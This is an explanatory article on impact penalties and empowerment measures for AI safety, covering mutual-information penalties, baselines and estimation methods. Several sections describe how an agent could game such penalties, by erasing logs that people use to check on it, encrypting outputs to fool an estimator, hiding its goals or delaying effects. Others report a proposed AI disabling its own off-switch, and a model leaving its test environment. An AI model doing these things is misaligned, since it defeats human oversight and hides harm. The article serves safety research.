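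It is also unsafe to exempt whatever people notice or learn. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies harm caused through people's beliefs. In one simulated kitchen, the floor is wet and a robot taking its shortest route knocks over the warning sign. The next person to come in thinks the floor is dry, slips and gets hurt. In another, the robot leaves a cupboard open. The person now correctly believes that there is food inside but can't tell that it has expired, so they eat it and get sick.

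Their solution gives the robot an extra reward at the end of its task, in proportion to how well the person can be expected to do afterwards, given what the person has seen. With this reward, the robot walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. It left the person no worse off in any of five experiments, whereas a robot with an unmodified reward left the person worse off in four. The method relies on knowing what the person values and how they will act, which the researchers wrote in by hand. A fallen warning sign and a harmlessly moved spoon can carry the same number of bits about what the robot did.

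Arbital raises the same objection to any rule that separates acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones. Low impact was appealing because it didn't require a definition of what people value, but deciding which effects of a cancer cure are acceptable does require one. Such a rule might still have a more modest use. Operators could approve a short list of consequences for each task and have the AI report every other large effect of its plan before it acts. This would still require an impact measure that misses nothing important.

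### A machine that resists being useful

Wentworth's objection in his AXRP interview concerns what happens after the AI has done its job. He imagined asking a low-impact AI for a material so strange that making it requires tiny machines and vast amounts of energy. The AI would make as little of it as possible. Filan suggested gradually raising the impact budget until there was enough material. Wentworth replied that people want the material for uses such as creating new industries, which is itself a huge impact, and that the AI would be "actively trying to prevent you from doing that".

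The warehouse numbers show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the AI supplies a recipe that, as far as an outside observer knows, could be any of 1,024. If people build factories around it, distant variables reveal which recipe it was and provide 10 bits. If nobody uses it, they provide none. With a penalty of a tenth of a point per bit, the AI avoids a one-point penalty if its work goes unused, so it has a reason to write the recipe unclearly or add a warning that puts people off. Designers could remove that incentive by exempting everything people do with the recipe from the penalty, but then the AI would not be penalized for a recipe that poisons the people who use it.

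## How an agent could lower its score

An AI that writes an unclear recipe so that nobody uses it has lowered its penalty without making anything safer. Arbital calls the general problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a penalty makes an agent drop its best plan, the next best may be almost the same plan, altered to fit a gap in the definition of impact. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The agent looks for the plan with the highest task score minus penalty, so if it can do the damage without raising the mutual information, it avoids the penalty and keeps the task score.

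### Committing to one plan

Suppose a gardening robot has eight equally good designs for a flower bed. If it picks one at random each spring, anyone who looks at the bed learns 3 bits about its choice, and the robot loses 1.5 points at a penalty of half a point per bit. The robot can avoid the penalty by planting the same design every year, because a predictable agent has an impact score of zero.

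The agent can also avoid the penalty and keep the variety. Suppose the measurement starts on 1 April from the known state s, which includes the robot's memory. If the robot chooses a design at random on 31 March and stores the result, anyone who knows s already knows the design. Seeing the flowers adds no information, so I(A; V | s) is zero. Designers could leave the memory out of s, but then the penalty would again count mere correlations, as it did with the café's umbrellas when s omitted the forecast.

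Intervening on the design solves this. If an experimenter sets the design regardless of what the memory contains, the flower bed still carries 3 bits of information about it. A baseline term also works, because it compares the bed with the one that would have grown without the robot, however the robot chose its design.

### Destroying an option

Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose a robot cleans a room every day for 30 days. Each morning that the vase is whole, the robot can break it or spare it, and this choice gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment. At a penalty of 0.1 points per bit, the robot loses 3 points over the month if it never breaks the vase. If it breaks the vase on the first day, it loses only 0.1 points, which is 2.9 points fewer.

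Putting the vase on a shelf that the robot can't reach would lower the penalty by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour the shelf. Leike and colleagues discuss a penalty on irreversible actions, which would favour it because someone can take the vase down again. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that methods based on reversibility suit only tasks that need no irreversible actions. A robot could not cook or demolish buildings under such a rule.

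Another reply is to penalise the *loss* of empowerment compared with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses exchanges, in which one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable. If the robot breaks the vase and installs a lamp that it can switch on and off, it loses 1 bit and gains 1 bit, so the penalty is zero. Rewarding empowerment instead would discourage the robot from breaking things, but would also encourage it to interfere with events that would limit its options. Krakovna and colleagues didn't see how to define a measure based on empowerment that avoids this, and the 2020 paper repeats the point.

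A baseline term on the condition of the vase helps if the designers apply it often enough. If the household cat would break the vase with a probability of 1%, a vase that is certain to be broken diverges from the baseline by log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Applying the term every evening deducts about 20 points from the robot's score over the month. Applying it only on the last day deducts 0.7 points, and the robot still gains by breaking the vase.

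### Erasing or blurring records

A penalty on the mutual information between an agent's actions and later world states also penalizes leaving evidence, so an agent could lower its score by making records of its actions less accurate or leaving them blank. Suppose a logbook records which of two equally likely routes a robot takes each day. After 30 days, it holds 30 bits about the robot's choices. If each entry had a 20% chance of being wrong, it would hold about 8 bits, and if the pages were blank, it would hold none.

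The robot has to erase every log entry to get its score to zero. If it blanked the page only on days when it broke something, a blank page would show that it had broken something, so it does best to erase the harmless entries too. This deprives the people who would have used the log to check on the robot. The robot has the same incentive to erase camera footage and witnesses' memories.

Designers could leave records out of V, and then the robot would gain nothing by altering them. But digital records are among the few things that carry information about an action over long distances, so a penalty on distant variables would lose much of what it measures.

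Having an experimenter set the robot's route doesn't solve this problem, because the page is blank whichever route is chosen. Adding a baseline term that compares the page with the one that would exist if the robot had stayed idle helps only partly. It would detect a blank page, but not a page that falsely records the robot as idle.

### The same end state whatever the agent does

The gardening robot could also plant any design it likes and then cover the bed with concrete. The end state is then always the same, so its entropy is zero and it provides no information about which design the robot chose, even though the garden is destroyed. A controller that cancels disturbances hides its actions in the same way. As an extreme case, Arbital warns that a naive impact measure might reach its minimum when an AI has frozen all the matter in the universe.

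A longer horizon makes this worse, because it gives the agent more time to erase the differences between outcomes. Measuring at earlier dates as well would help, since the flowers would count while they were still visible. Information flow is zero if the experimenter tries only the eight designs, each followed by concrete, but positive if the experimenter also tries leaving the bed alone. The baseline term is more reliable. If the chance of somebody paving the bed without the robot was 1 in 1,000, making concrete certain is a divergence of 9.97 bits from the baseline.

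### Delaying effects past the horizon

Suppose V is the state of a garden after 30 days, and a robot is equally likely to plant an invasive vine or not. A planted vine has a 1% chance of sprouting by day 30 and a 99% chance by day 60. The mutual information between the robot's choice and the garden's state is then 0.005 bits on day 30 and 0.96 bits on day 60. At 5 points per bit, the penalty is 0.025 points using day 30, but would be 4.8 points using day 60. To lower its day-30 penalty, a robot choosing between a fast vine and a slow one would plant the slow one.

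Measuring at a later date still leaves any effects after that date uncounted, and effects that have to travel through noisy intermediate steps fade in the meantime. Designers could instead draw the date at random, with each further step less likely than the one before. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure an agent's influence on the future. If the chance of looking one step further ahead is always 99%, the average delay is about 100 steps, and there is no date after which effects are never counted. But an effect that starts after 460 steps is counted only about 1% of the time, so an agent could still lower its score by delaying its effects.

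### What the repairs leave open

| What the agent does | Baseline term | Interventions | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one plan | Solves it | Solve it | No effect |
| Destroys an option | Solves it if applied throughout | No effect | No effect |
| Erases or blurs records | Helps partly | No effect | No effect |
| Always causes the same end state | Solves it | Help if leaving the world alone is one of the actions tried | Makes it worse |
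| Delays the effect | No effect | No effect | Solves it up to the new date |

The baseline term helps most often, but it also creates an incentive to make the world match what would have happened without the agent's actions. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. In another, it alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

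Armstrong noticed another problem, which arises when two AIs share a task and either would take over if the other stopped. Each AI compares the world with one in which it does nothing, and concludes that its impact is close to zero because its partner would have done almost the same work. Arbital adds that an AI working alone could build such a partner during one task and benefit from it in the next.

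### Agents that hide their goals

Amodei and colleagues described better versions of an empowerment penalty as a challenge for future research. Ten years later, no machine-learning preprint appears to report an experiment that penalises empowerment or action-to-state information as a safety measure, so the evidence has to come from related work.

The closest experiment is by Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. They trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals earns a reward, to maximise

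reward + β I(S; G),

where G is the goal and S is the state Alice is in. With a positive β, Alice gains by letting her position reveal the goal, and with a negative β she gains by hiding it. In a second version, they replaced the states with the information that her actions reveal about the goal. A second agent, Bob, must work out the goal by watching her, but Alice trains alone, with no model of him.

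The first game takes place on a 5×5 grid with the goals in the two top corners. Reaching the correct corner earns 1 point, and reaching the wrong one loses 1. With β = 0.025, Alice heads left or right immediately, so her first move reveals the goal. With β = −0.025, she goes straight up and turns only when she has to. Both routes are equally short, so hiding the goal doesn't lengthen her path. The experiment used five trained Alices of each kind and ten trained Bobs for each Alice, and the reported results are for the best Bob. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it.

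In the second game, Alice and Bob need a key to get through the correct door. Alice can take a key that fits only that door, or a master key that lies on a longer path and doesn't reveal where she is going. Without an information term, she always took the shortest path, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every round. With a penalty on the information in her actions (β = −0.25), she took the detour to the master key about half the time, and Bob beat or tied her in far fewer than half the rounds.

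In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, Alice lost points for revealing information, and she reached the same goals by longer but less revealing routes. The experiment doesn't test an impact penalty, because the researchers wanted Alice to compete well and their games contain nothing for her to damage.

An impact penalty would have a similar effect on goals. If the goal G influences the later world only through the action, the data-processing inequality gives

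I(G; V | s) ≤ I(A; V | s).

Reducing the right-hand side to zero therefore makes it impossible to infer the agent's goal from what it did. In the same paper that discussed penalising empowerment, Amodei and colleagues suggested rewarding "goal transparency", which means making it easy for an outside observer to infer what an agent is trying to do. They thought actions with many side effects might be harder to trace to a goal. A designer who wanted both to penalise empowerment and to reward goal transparency would be pushing related quantities in opposite directions.

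### Agents that seek influence

Researchers have rewarded empowerment more often than they have penalised it, and their results suggest what a penalty would discourage. Ji and colleagues trained one set of behaviours to estimate how much influence an agent has from each state, and a second policy to move to the states where it has most. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per run after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods without outside rewards. The agent collected wood, built a crafting table and used it to make tools, and early in training it put up a shelter of plants and tables. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies.

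With the sign reversed, the same measure would discourage collecting resources and tools, as Amodei and colleagues hoped. It would also discourage survival, because a dead player has no influence, so a penalised robot could reduce its penalty by wrecking itself.

Ji and colleagues' simulated soccer player shows how the destroyed-option problem might look. When they measured influence over the ball, the player walked up to it and stayed close. Other policies then kicked it in different directions. They describe this as gathering power and then spending it. They also note that a player has little influence over a ball in the corner of the arena. A penalised player standing next to the ball could therefore lower its score by kicking the ball into a corner.

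A software agent's score rises when it gains access to a system. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a test on a shop's administration website with the automatic login removed. The estimated empowerment rose sharply when an agent entered a valid username and password and stayed low after invalid attempts, although neither earned a reward. Penalizing the measure would make an agent reluctant to log in, which would help if it had found somebody else's password but get in the way if logging in were part of its job.

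*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent rewarded for keeping its options open would seek power for its own sake. The argument is theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated several such agents interacting. In one experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum maximised its influence over its own angle. When one pendulum's motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually swung upright and held the other back through the cord. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could end up upright.

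Shah and colleagues then made one pendulum maximise the other's empowerment. The helped pendulum could stand up even though its motors were too weak for it to do so alone. But helping one agent can leave the helpers worse off. In a simulated flock of 100, they had every agent increase the empowerment of a single leader. The others gave up their freedom to choose a direction and flew together, while the leader flew the opposite way.

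### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found a similar harm to people the assistant had not been asked to help. Their 5×5 grid worlds contain a simulated user, a simulated bystander, an assistant, boxes and walls. They measured influence as the mutual information between a person's next three moves and the state of the world afterwards, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence with a trained assistant than with one acting at random.

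The experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. One kind learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
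| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. Some assistants that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't bring them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The goal-inferring assistants repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the other assistants already expected the bystander to move at random.

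In a smaller trial, the assistant's reward was the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's influence rose in 52% and showed no significant change in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The worlds are tiny, and a random assistant is an odd baseline because it may also block people. But the same layouts gave very different results under different objectives, so the losses came from what the assistants learned to do, not just from cramped rooms.

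### Protecting people's influence instead

Some researchers propose measuring the influence of the people around an AI and making the AI preserve or increase it. The AI's own influence then matters only through its effect on theirs. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop such an objective for an AI that doesn't know what anyone wants. They start from the individual power that appeared in the previous section. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for delay. With the settings used here, the person's power is

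I = log₂ Σ C(g)².

Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

where the sum runs over people. Two people with 1 bit each have P = 0. If the AI takes away one person's last bit and raises the other's power to 10 bits, P falls slightly below zero, and no increase for the second person can bring it back. The AI then adds up this quantity over future times, with later times counting less, and chooses actions with a higher long-term total more often. It doesn't always choose the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some aspects of power.

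This objective removes several of the incentives described above. A robot that breaks the owner's vase on the first day gains nothing from reducing its own options, and it loses points if the owner can no longer achieve something as a result. Covering the garden with concrete lowers the power of anyone who might have wanted flowers there. Erasing a log counts against the robot if people could have used the log to reach their goals. A slow-growing vine also counts against it, though less than a fast-growing one.

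Heitzig and Potham also derive how such an AI would treat people who make mistakes. It would stop adding options when more would cause too many errors, at about six for a moderately careful person in one model, whereas an AI that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many as possible. In another model, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the AI asks for one confirmation before it obeys. By their formula, this raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The AI also commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

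Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, since destroying it would permanently remove the help that people rely on. It might even disable the pause button if people depended on the AI heavily enough. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make them cooperate worse. And it could gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people's power grew too.

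The calculation depends on a model of the world, a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave, and errors in any of these could make a harmful plan look empowering. The 2026 paper is theoretical, but an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes a small test in which a locked door separates a simulated person from part of a grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

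Heitzig and Potham also mention limiting an AI that has some other task by requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting value. This would be closer to an impact penalty, but they warn that sometimes no plan might satisfy the limit.

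## Estimating the information

Designers need a program that calculates influence in bits, whether they want to penalise an agent's influence or protect people's. The examples so far took only arithmetic because each channel was a table with a few rows. In larger worlds nobody can write the table down, so designers have to estimate the influence. The estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and an agent penalised per bit can exploit one that is too low.

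### Listing every outcome

If the designers know the channel p(v | a, s) and have chosen the action probabilities p(a), they can compute I(A; V | s) exactly with the divergence formula from the first section. Computing empowerment takes more work because they also have to find the p(a) that maximizes the result.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) calculates this information for an agent in a 5×5 grid that has to keep eating at either of two food sources, which fill and empty at random. The agent's situation is its position, its energy and its beliefs about the food. Even with beliefs rounded to the nearest tenth, there are more than 90,000 situations. For each one, the program lists every sequence of n actions and works out what the agent might observe at the end. Results for one situation can't be reused for another. The agent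 has five possible actions, so there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from them. Leaving out sequences can only lower the estimate, so a penalty based on it may be too small. An upper limit can be calculated without listing any sequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that over T steps, even an agent that reacts to what it sees has an empowerment of at most T times the logarithm of its number of actions. For ten steps and five actions, that is 23.2 bits.

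### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard method for finding the best p(a) in 1972. It starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average outcome, p(v) = Σ p(a) p(v | a).
2. For each action, compute the divergence of its outcome from the average, D(a) = D( p(v | a) ‖ p(v) ).
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power D(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

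As *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (2020) writes it, with the logarithms here in bits, the rule is

p_new(a) = p(a) 2^D(a) / Σ p(a′) 2^D(a′).

Suppose the vase is now sturdier and the household cat is gone. The vase never breaks if the robot goes around it and breaks half the time if the robot goes through. If the robot takes each route with equal probability, the vase breaks a quarter of the time. The divergence for going around is log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For going through, it is ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits. The mutual information is their average, 0.311 bits. The new weights are 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 for going around and 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577 for going through. Dividing by their sum, 1.244, gives probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464.

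| Round | Probability of going through | D(around) | D(through) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In every row, the empowerment lies between the mutual information and the larger of the two divergences, so the program can stop when those two bounds are close enough. After three rounds, the empowerment is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits.

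Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's program usually needed about 50 rounds to meet its stopping threshold of 0.00001. According to *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024), the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy ε grows no faster than log(log m / ε), where m is the number of actions. Few rounds are therefore needed, and most of the computing time comes from the long list of action sequences. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses the same rule for a finite list of actions whose results vary continuously, with an integral in place of the sum over outcomes.

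### Linear systems and water-filling

When the actions vary continuously too, there is an exact solution if the later state depends linearly on the actions and the noise follows a bell curve. Shah and colleagues used it for their pendulums and flocks. They first simulate the system with no control at all and calculate how much a small push at each moment would change the state t steps later. These sensitivities form a matrix F. If Σ describes how widely the agent varies its pushes and N describes the noise, then

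empowerment = max ½ log₂ ( |FΣFᵀ + N| / |N| ),

where |·| is the determinant. The maximum is over every Σ whose variances add up to at most a fixed budget P, which stands for the strength of the motors.

A change of coordinates splits the problem into separate directions. Direction i has an effective noise nᵢ, which is large if the surroundings disturb that direction a lot or if the pushes hardly affect it. The best plan gives direction i a variance of

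pᵢ = max(w − nᵢ, 0),

with the level w chosen to use up the budget. The result is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Suppose three directions have effective noise 1, 2 and 6, and the budget is 5. The water settles at w = 4, so the first direction gets 3 units, the second gets 2 and the third stays dry. The empowerment is ½ log₂ (1 + 3/1) + ½ log₂ (1 + 2/2) = 1.5 bits. Splitting the budget equally would give 1.32 bits.

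The estimate depends on the budget. With 20 units instead of 5, the same system has 3.1 bits. The linear approximation also ignores thresholds. If a robot's arm rests ten centimetres from a vase, small pushes don't affect the vase, so the sensitivity and the estimated influence are both zero, even though one large swing would smash it.

### Systems without noise

The water-filling formula divides by the noise, so removing the noise makes the result infinite. For example, if a robot could slide a chair to any point on a 1-metre track with perfect precision, and an observer could measure the chair's position exactly, the robot could encode any amount of information in the digits of that position.

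A little measurement error makes the answer finite. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the chair's position provides at most about 7.9 bits about what the robot did. With an error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the limit is about 17.9 bits. The figure depends mostly on the instrument, but comparisons between figures made with the same instrument don't. For example, a 2-metre track gives 1 bit more than a 1-metre track with either instrument.

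Daubt and Redder (2026) build on this in *C-STEP*. Small noise that is the same in every state subtracts the same amount from each state's empowerment, so it doesn't change which states offer the most influence. They therefore drop the noise term and define the empowerment of a deterministic system as the logarithm of the volume of states it can reach within a fixed time without a collision. To estimate this for a drone, their program simulates 150 random one-second flights, draws a hull around the end points and subtracts the parts where flights crashed.

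They multiplied the drone's reward for approaching its target by this logarithm and tested it on 100 simulated courses with a gap of varying width. The drone succeeded on 82% of the courses without the extra factor and on 99% with the most cautious setting, though it then took 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.6.

This works for comparing states, but a penalty also needs an absolute figure. The logarithm of a volume depends on the units, so measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds 19.9 bits in three dimensions. If the agent is penalized at every step and can choose when to finish, those extra bits would push it to stop early. For a similar reason, C-STEP has a scaling constant that the designer must set by hand.

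### Guessing the action from the result

A web page or a city has too many possible states for any of these methods. Researchers instead train a neural network on examples. Most of these neural network methods produce *variational bounds*, which are always on one side of the true value and approach it as the network improves.

The simplest uses a decoder, a network that looks at the later state v and assigns a probability g(a | v) to each action the agent might have taken. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, review this bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced in 2003:

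I(A; V) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ g(a | v).

If an agent has eight equally likely actions, H(A) is 3 bits. If the decoder always gives the true action a probability of one half, the average base-2 logarithm of that probability is −1, so the later state provides at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits about the action. The true value exceeds this bound by the average divergence between the correct probabilities of the actions, given v, and the decoder's guesses.

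A lower bound works well for training an agent to seek influence, because if training raises the bound to 2 bits, the true influence is at least 2 bits. It works poorly as a penalty, because the agent can lower the bound without reducing its true influence. Suppose an agent posts one of 1,024 equally likely messages on a public server, and a decoder that can read the message gives an estimate of 10 bits. If the agent encrypts the message and stores the key in another file, the server still holds 10 bits of information about the message, but a decoder that hasn't learned to decrypt it gives an estimate of zero. With a penalty of 0.1 points per bit, encryption lowers the agent's penalty by one point.

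Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, so it would favour any effect that the decoder happens to decode poorly, even if the agent never planned to exploit that weakness. Designers could keep retraining the decoder, but the penalty would always be weakest for effects that the decoder had not yet been trained on.

### Bounding the information from above

A penalty needs a figure that is never below the true value. For any fixed reference distribution q(v),

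I(A; V) ≤ Σ p(a) D( p(v | a) ‖ q(v) ).

This follows from the baseline identity, since the right-hand side exceeds the mutual information by the divergence of the average outcome from q. So if an agent brings the right-hand side down to 2 bits, the mutual information is at most 2 bits, whatever q is.

A poor choice of q makes the bound loose. For the original vase and a robot that tosses a fair coin, using the no-robot baseline as q gives 3.25 bits, while the true value is 0.92. Designers can train q to predict the outcomes better, or use a method that Poole and colleagues describe. It samples K actions with their results and, for each result, uses the average channel of the other K − 1 actions as the reference. Including the action that produced the result in the average gives a lower bound instead. With two sampled actions, the bounds for the vase are 0.46 and 3.25 bits, and with 64 they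 are 0.91 and 0.93.

All this requires the true channel. If the designers replace p(v | a) with a learned model m(v | a) and average log₂ [m(v | a) / q(v)] over real outcomes, the result is

I(A; V) + D( p(v) ‖ q(v) ) − average of D( p(v | a) ‖ m(v | a) ).

The model's errors reduce the penalty, so it may no longer be an upper bound. An agent could again lower its penalty by acting where the model predicts badly.

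Records alone also cannot provide the upper bound. Suppose a secret table assigns every possible state of a large database to one of two actions, and the agent always moves the database to a random state assigned to the action it takes. The state then fully determines the action. But if no state occurs twice in the records, they look exactly as they would if the agent had no influence.

### What samples can certify

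The number of samples also limits how large a reliable lower bound on mutual information can be. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and, whatever the distribution, returns a figure no higher than the true value 99% of the time. They proved that for any distribution and N of at least 50, this figure is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits) with a probability of at least 96%.

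A million samples can therefore certify about 47 bits. The notebook from an earlier section, which records a thousand choices among eight actions, holds 3,000 bits. Certifying that many would take about 10^450 samples.

The paper's related result on divergence shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a town's records cover 1,000 nights without a blackout, and designers want to know how far a night with a certain blackout diverges from an ordinary night. If blackouts happen on one ordinary night in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits. If they happen on one in a billion, it is about 30. But even at the one-in-1,000 rate, a run of 1,000 nights without a blackout happens 37% of the time, so a method that seldom overstates the divergence can't report much more than 10 bits from these records.

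InfoNCE, the most popular estimator, trains a network to pick out the later state that was paired with an action from K candidates. Poole and colleagues proved that it gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but its estimate can never exceed log₂ K. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that it underestimates even when the true value is within that limit. If the true mutual information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. The network learns the ratio of probabilities only up to an unknown factor. Ryu and colleagues determine that factor by adding a case in which none of the candidates is the paired state, and they got much less biased estimates.

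McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound. Their method trains one model to predict V and another to predict V from A, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. On artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, it gave an estimate of 150 bits, while an InfoNCE estimator with 128 samples per step gave 7. It estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, it gave about −2.5 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Because the estimate can be too high or too low, the method is better suited to measuring impact than to penalizing it.

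### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* applies InfoNCE to agents that read and write text. It measures a quantity called effective empowerment, the mutual information between an action and a later state under the agent's own policy. This is closer to the impact formula than to empowerment proper, because it doesn't search for the action probabilities that maximize this information.

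The estimator samples an observation, the action that followed and an observation from a random later moment. A small language model converts the text of each into a list of numbers. One network scores how well the later observation fits the earlier one, and a second network scores how well it fits the earlier observation and the action together. The estimate is the second score minus the first, averaged over the samples. Each score contains an unknown term that the subtraction may not fully cancel, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true mutual information.

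In two text games, one about moving through a grid of boxes and the other the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers could count outcomes. Across the games' states, the rank correlation between the estimates and the counts was 0.80 to 0.94. They then had a language model reword the game descriptions, which made counting unreliable because every new wording looked like a new state. The estimator's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the Tower of Hanoi, against 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. But in another comparison, the average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295.

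The main claim is that more capable agents have more influence. The team tested this on WebArena, a set of copied websites where agents carry out tasks, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk.

| Setting | Agents compared | Relation between estimated influence and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of GitLab and Reddit, and a shop's administration pages | Four models | Strong (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) |
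| An online shop | The same four | None |
| Airline customer service | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Both rose with size |
| Retail customer service | The same three | Reversed |

Across all the web results, the rank correlation is only 0.39, which is still better than simpler measures such as the number of different pages visited. Each of the three strong correlations is based on four models. In the retail setting, where almost every attempt failed, the smaller models called tools that didn't exist and got a variety of error messages, which the estimator counted as influence.

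One Qwen model left the copied site for the real internet in 40% of its Reddit runs, and its estimated influence was high although it seldom finished the task. This distorts the estimate as a measure of ability, but an impact penalty should react to an agent that leaves its test environment.

### Long texts, files and websites

A language model's action may be a page of text that nobody has written before, so counting repeated actions won't work. The model's own probabilities give the exact probability of a command given the reasoning the model wrote first, but the impact formula needs the probability given the situation alone, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written.

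Many different texts also have the same effect. For example, two commands that list the same folder differ only in spelling, but if V includes the computer's command history, that difference counts as impact. Designers could instead group commands that leave the rest of the machine in the same state.

Designers can copy a file system, run a command in the copy and read off the result, so they have the true channel instead of a learned model. If the result is always the same, the upper bound for an action reduces to log₂ [1/q(v)], the number of bits that the reference model needs to describe the new state v. If the reference model gives a wiped disk a probability of one in a million, the bound for wiping the disk is about 20 bits, while the bound for saving a page of original text may be several hundred. Recording only the names and sizes of files would lower the bound for the page, but would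 miss a change of one digit in a payroll file.

Designers can't copy a live website in this way, because other people use it and its owner controls the server. They have to model how the site and its users respond, and errors in that model lower the penalty. Even for a file system, comparing each step of a 100-step task with 63 alternative actions takes 6,300 extra runs in copies of the machine. In WebArena, training the learned estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the agents' runs.
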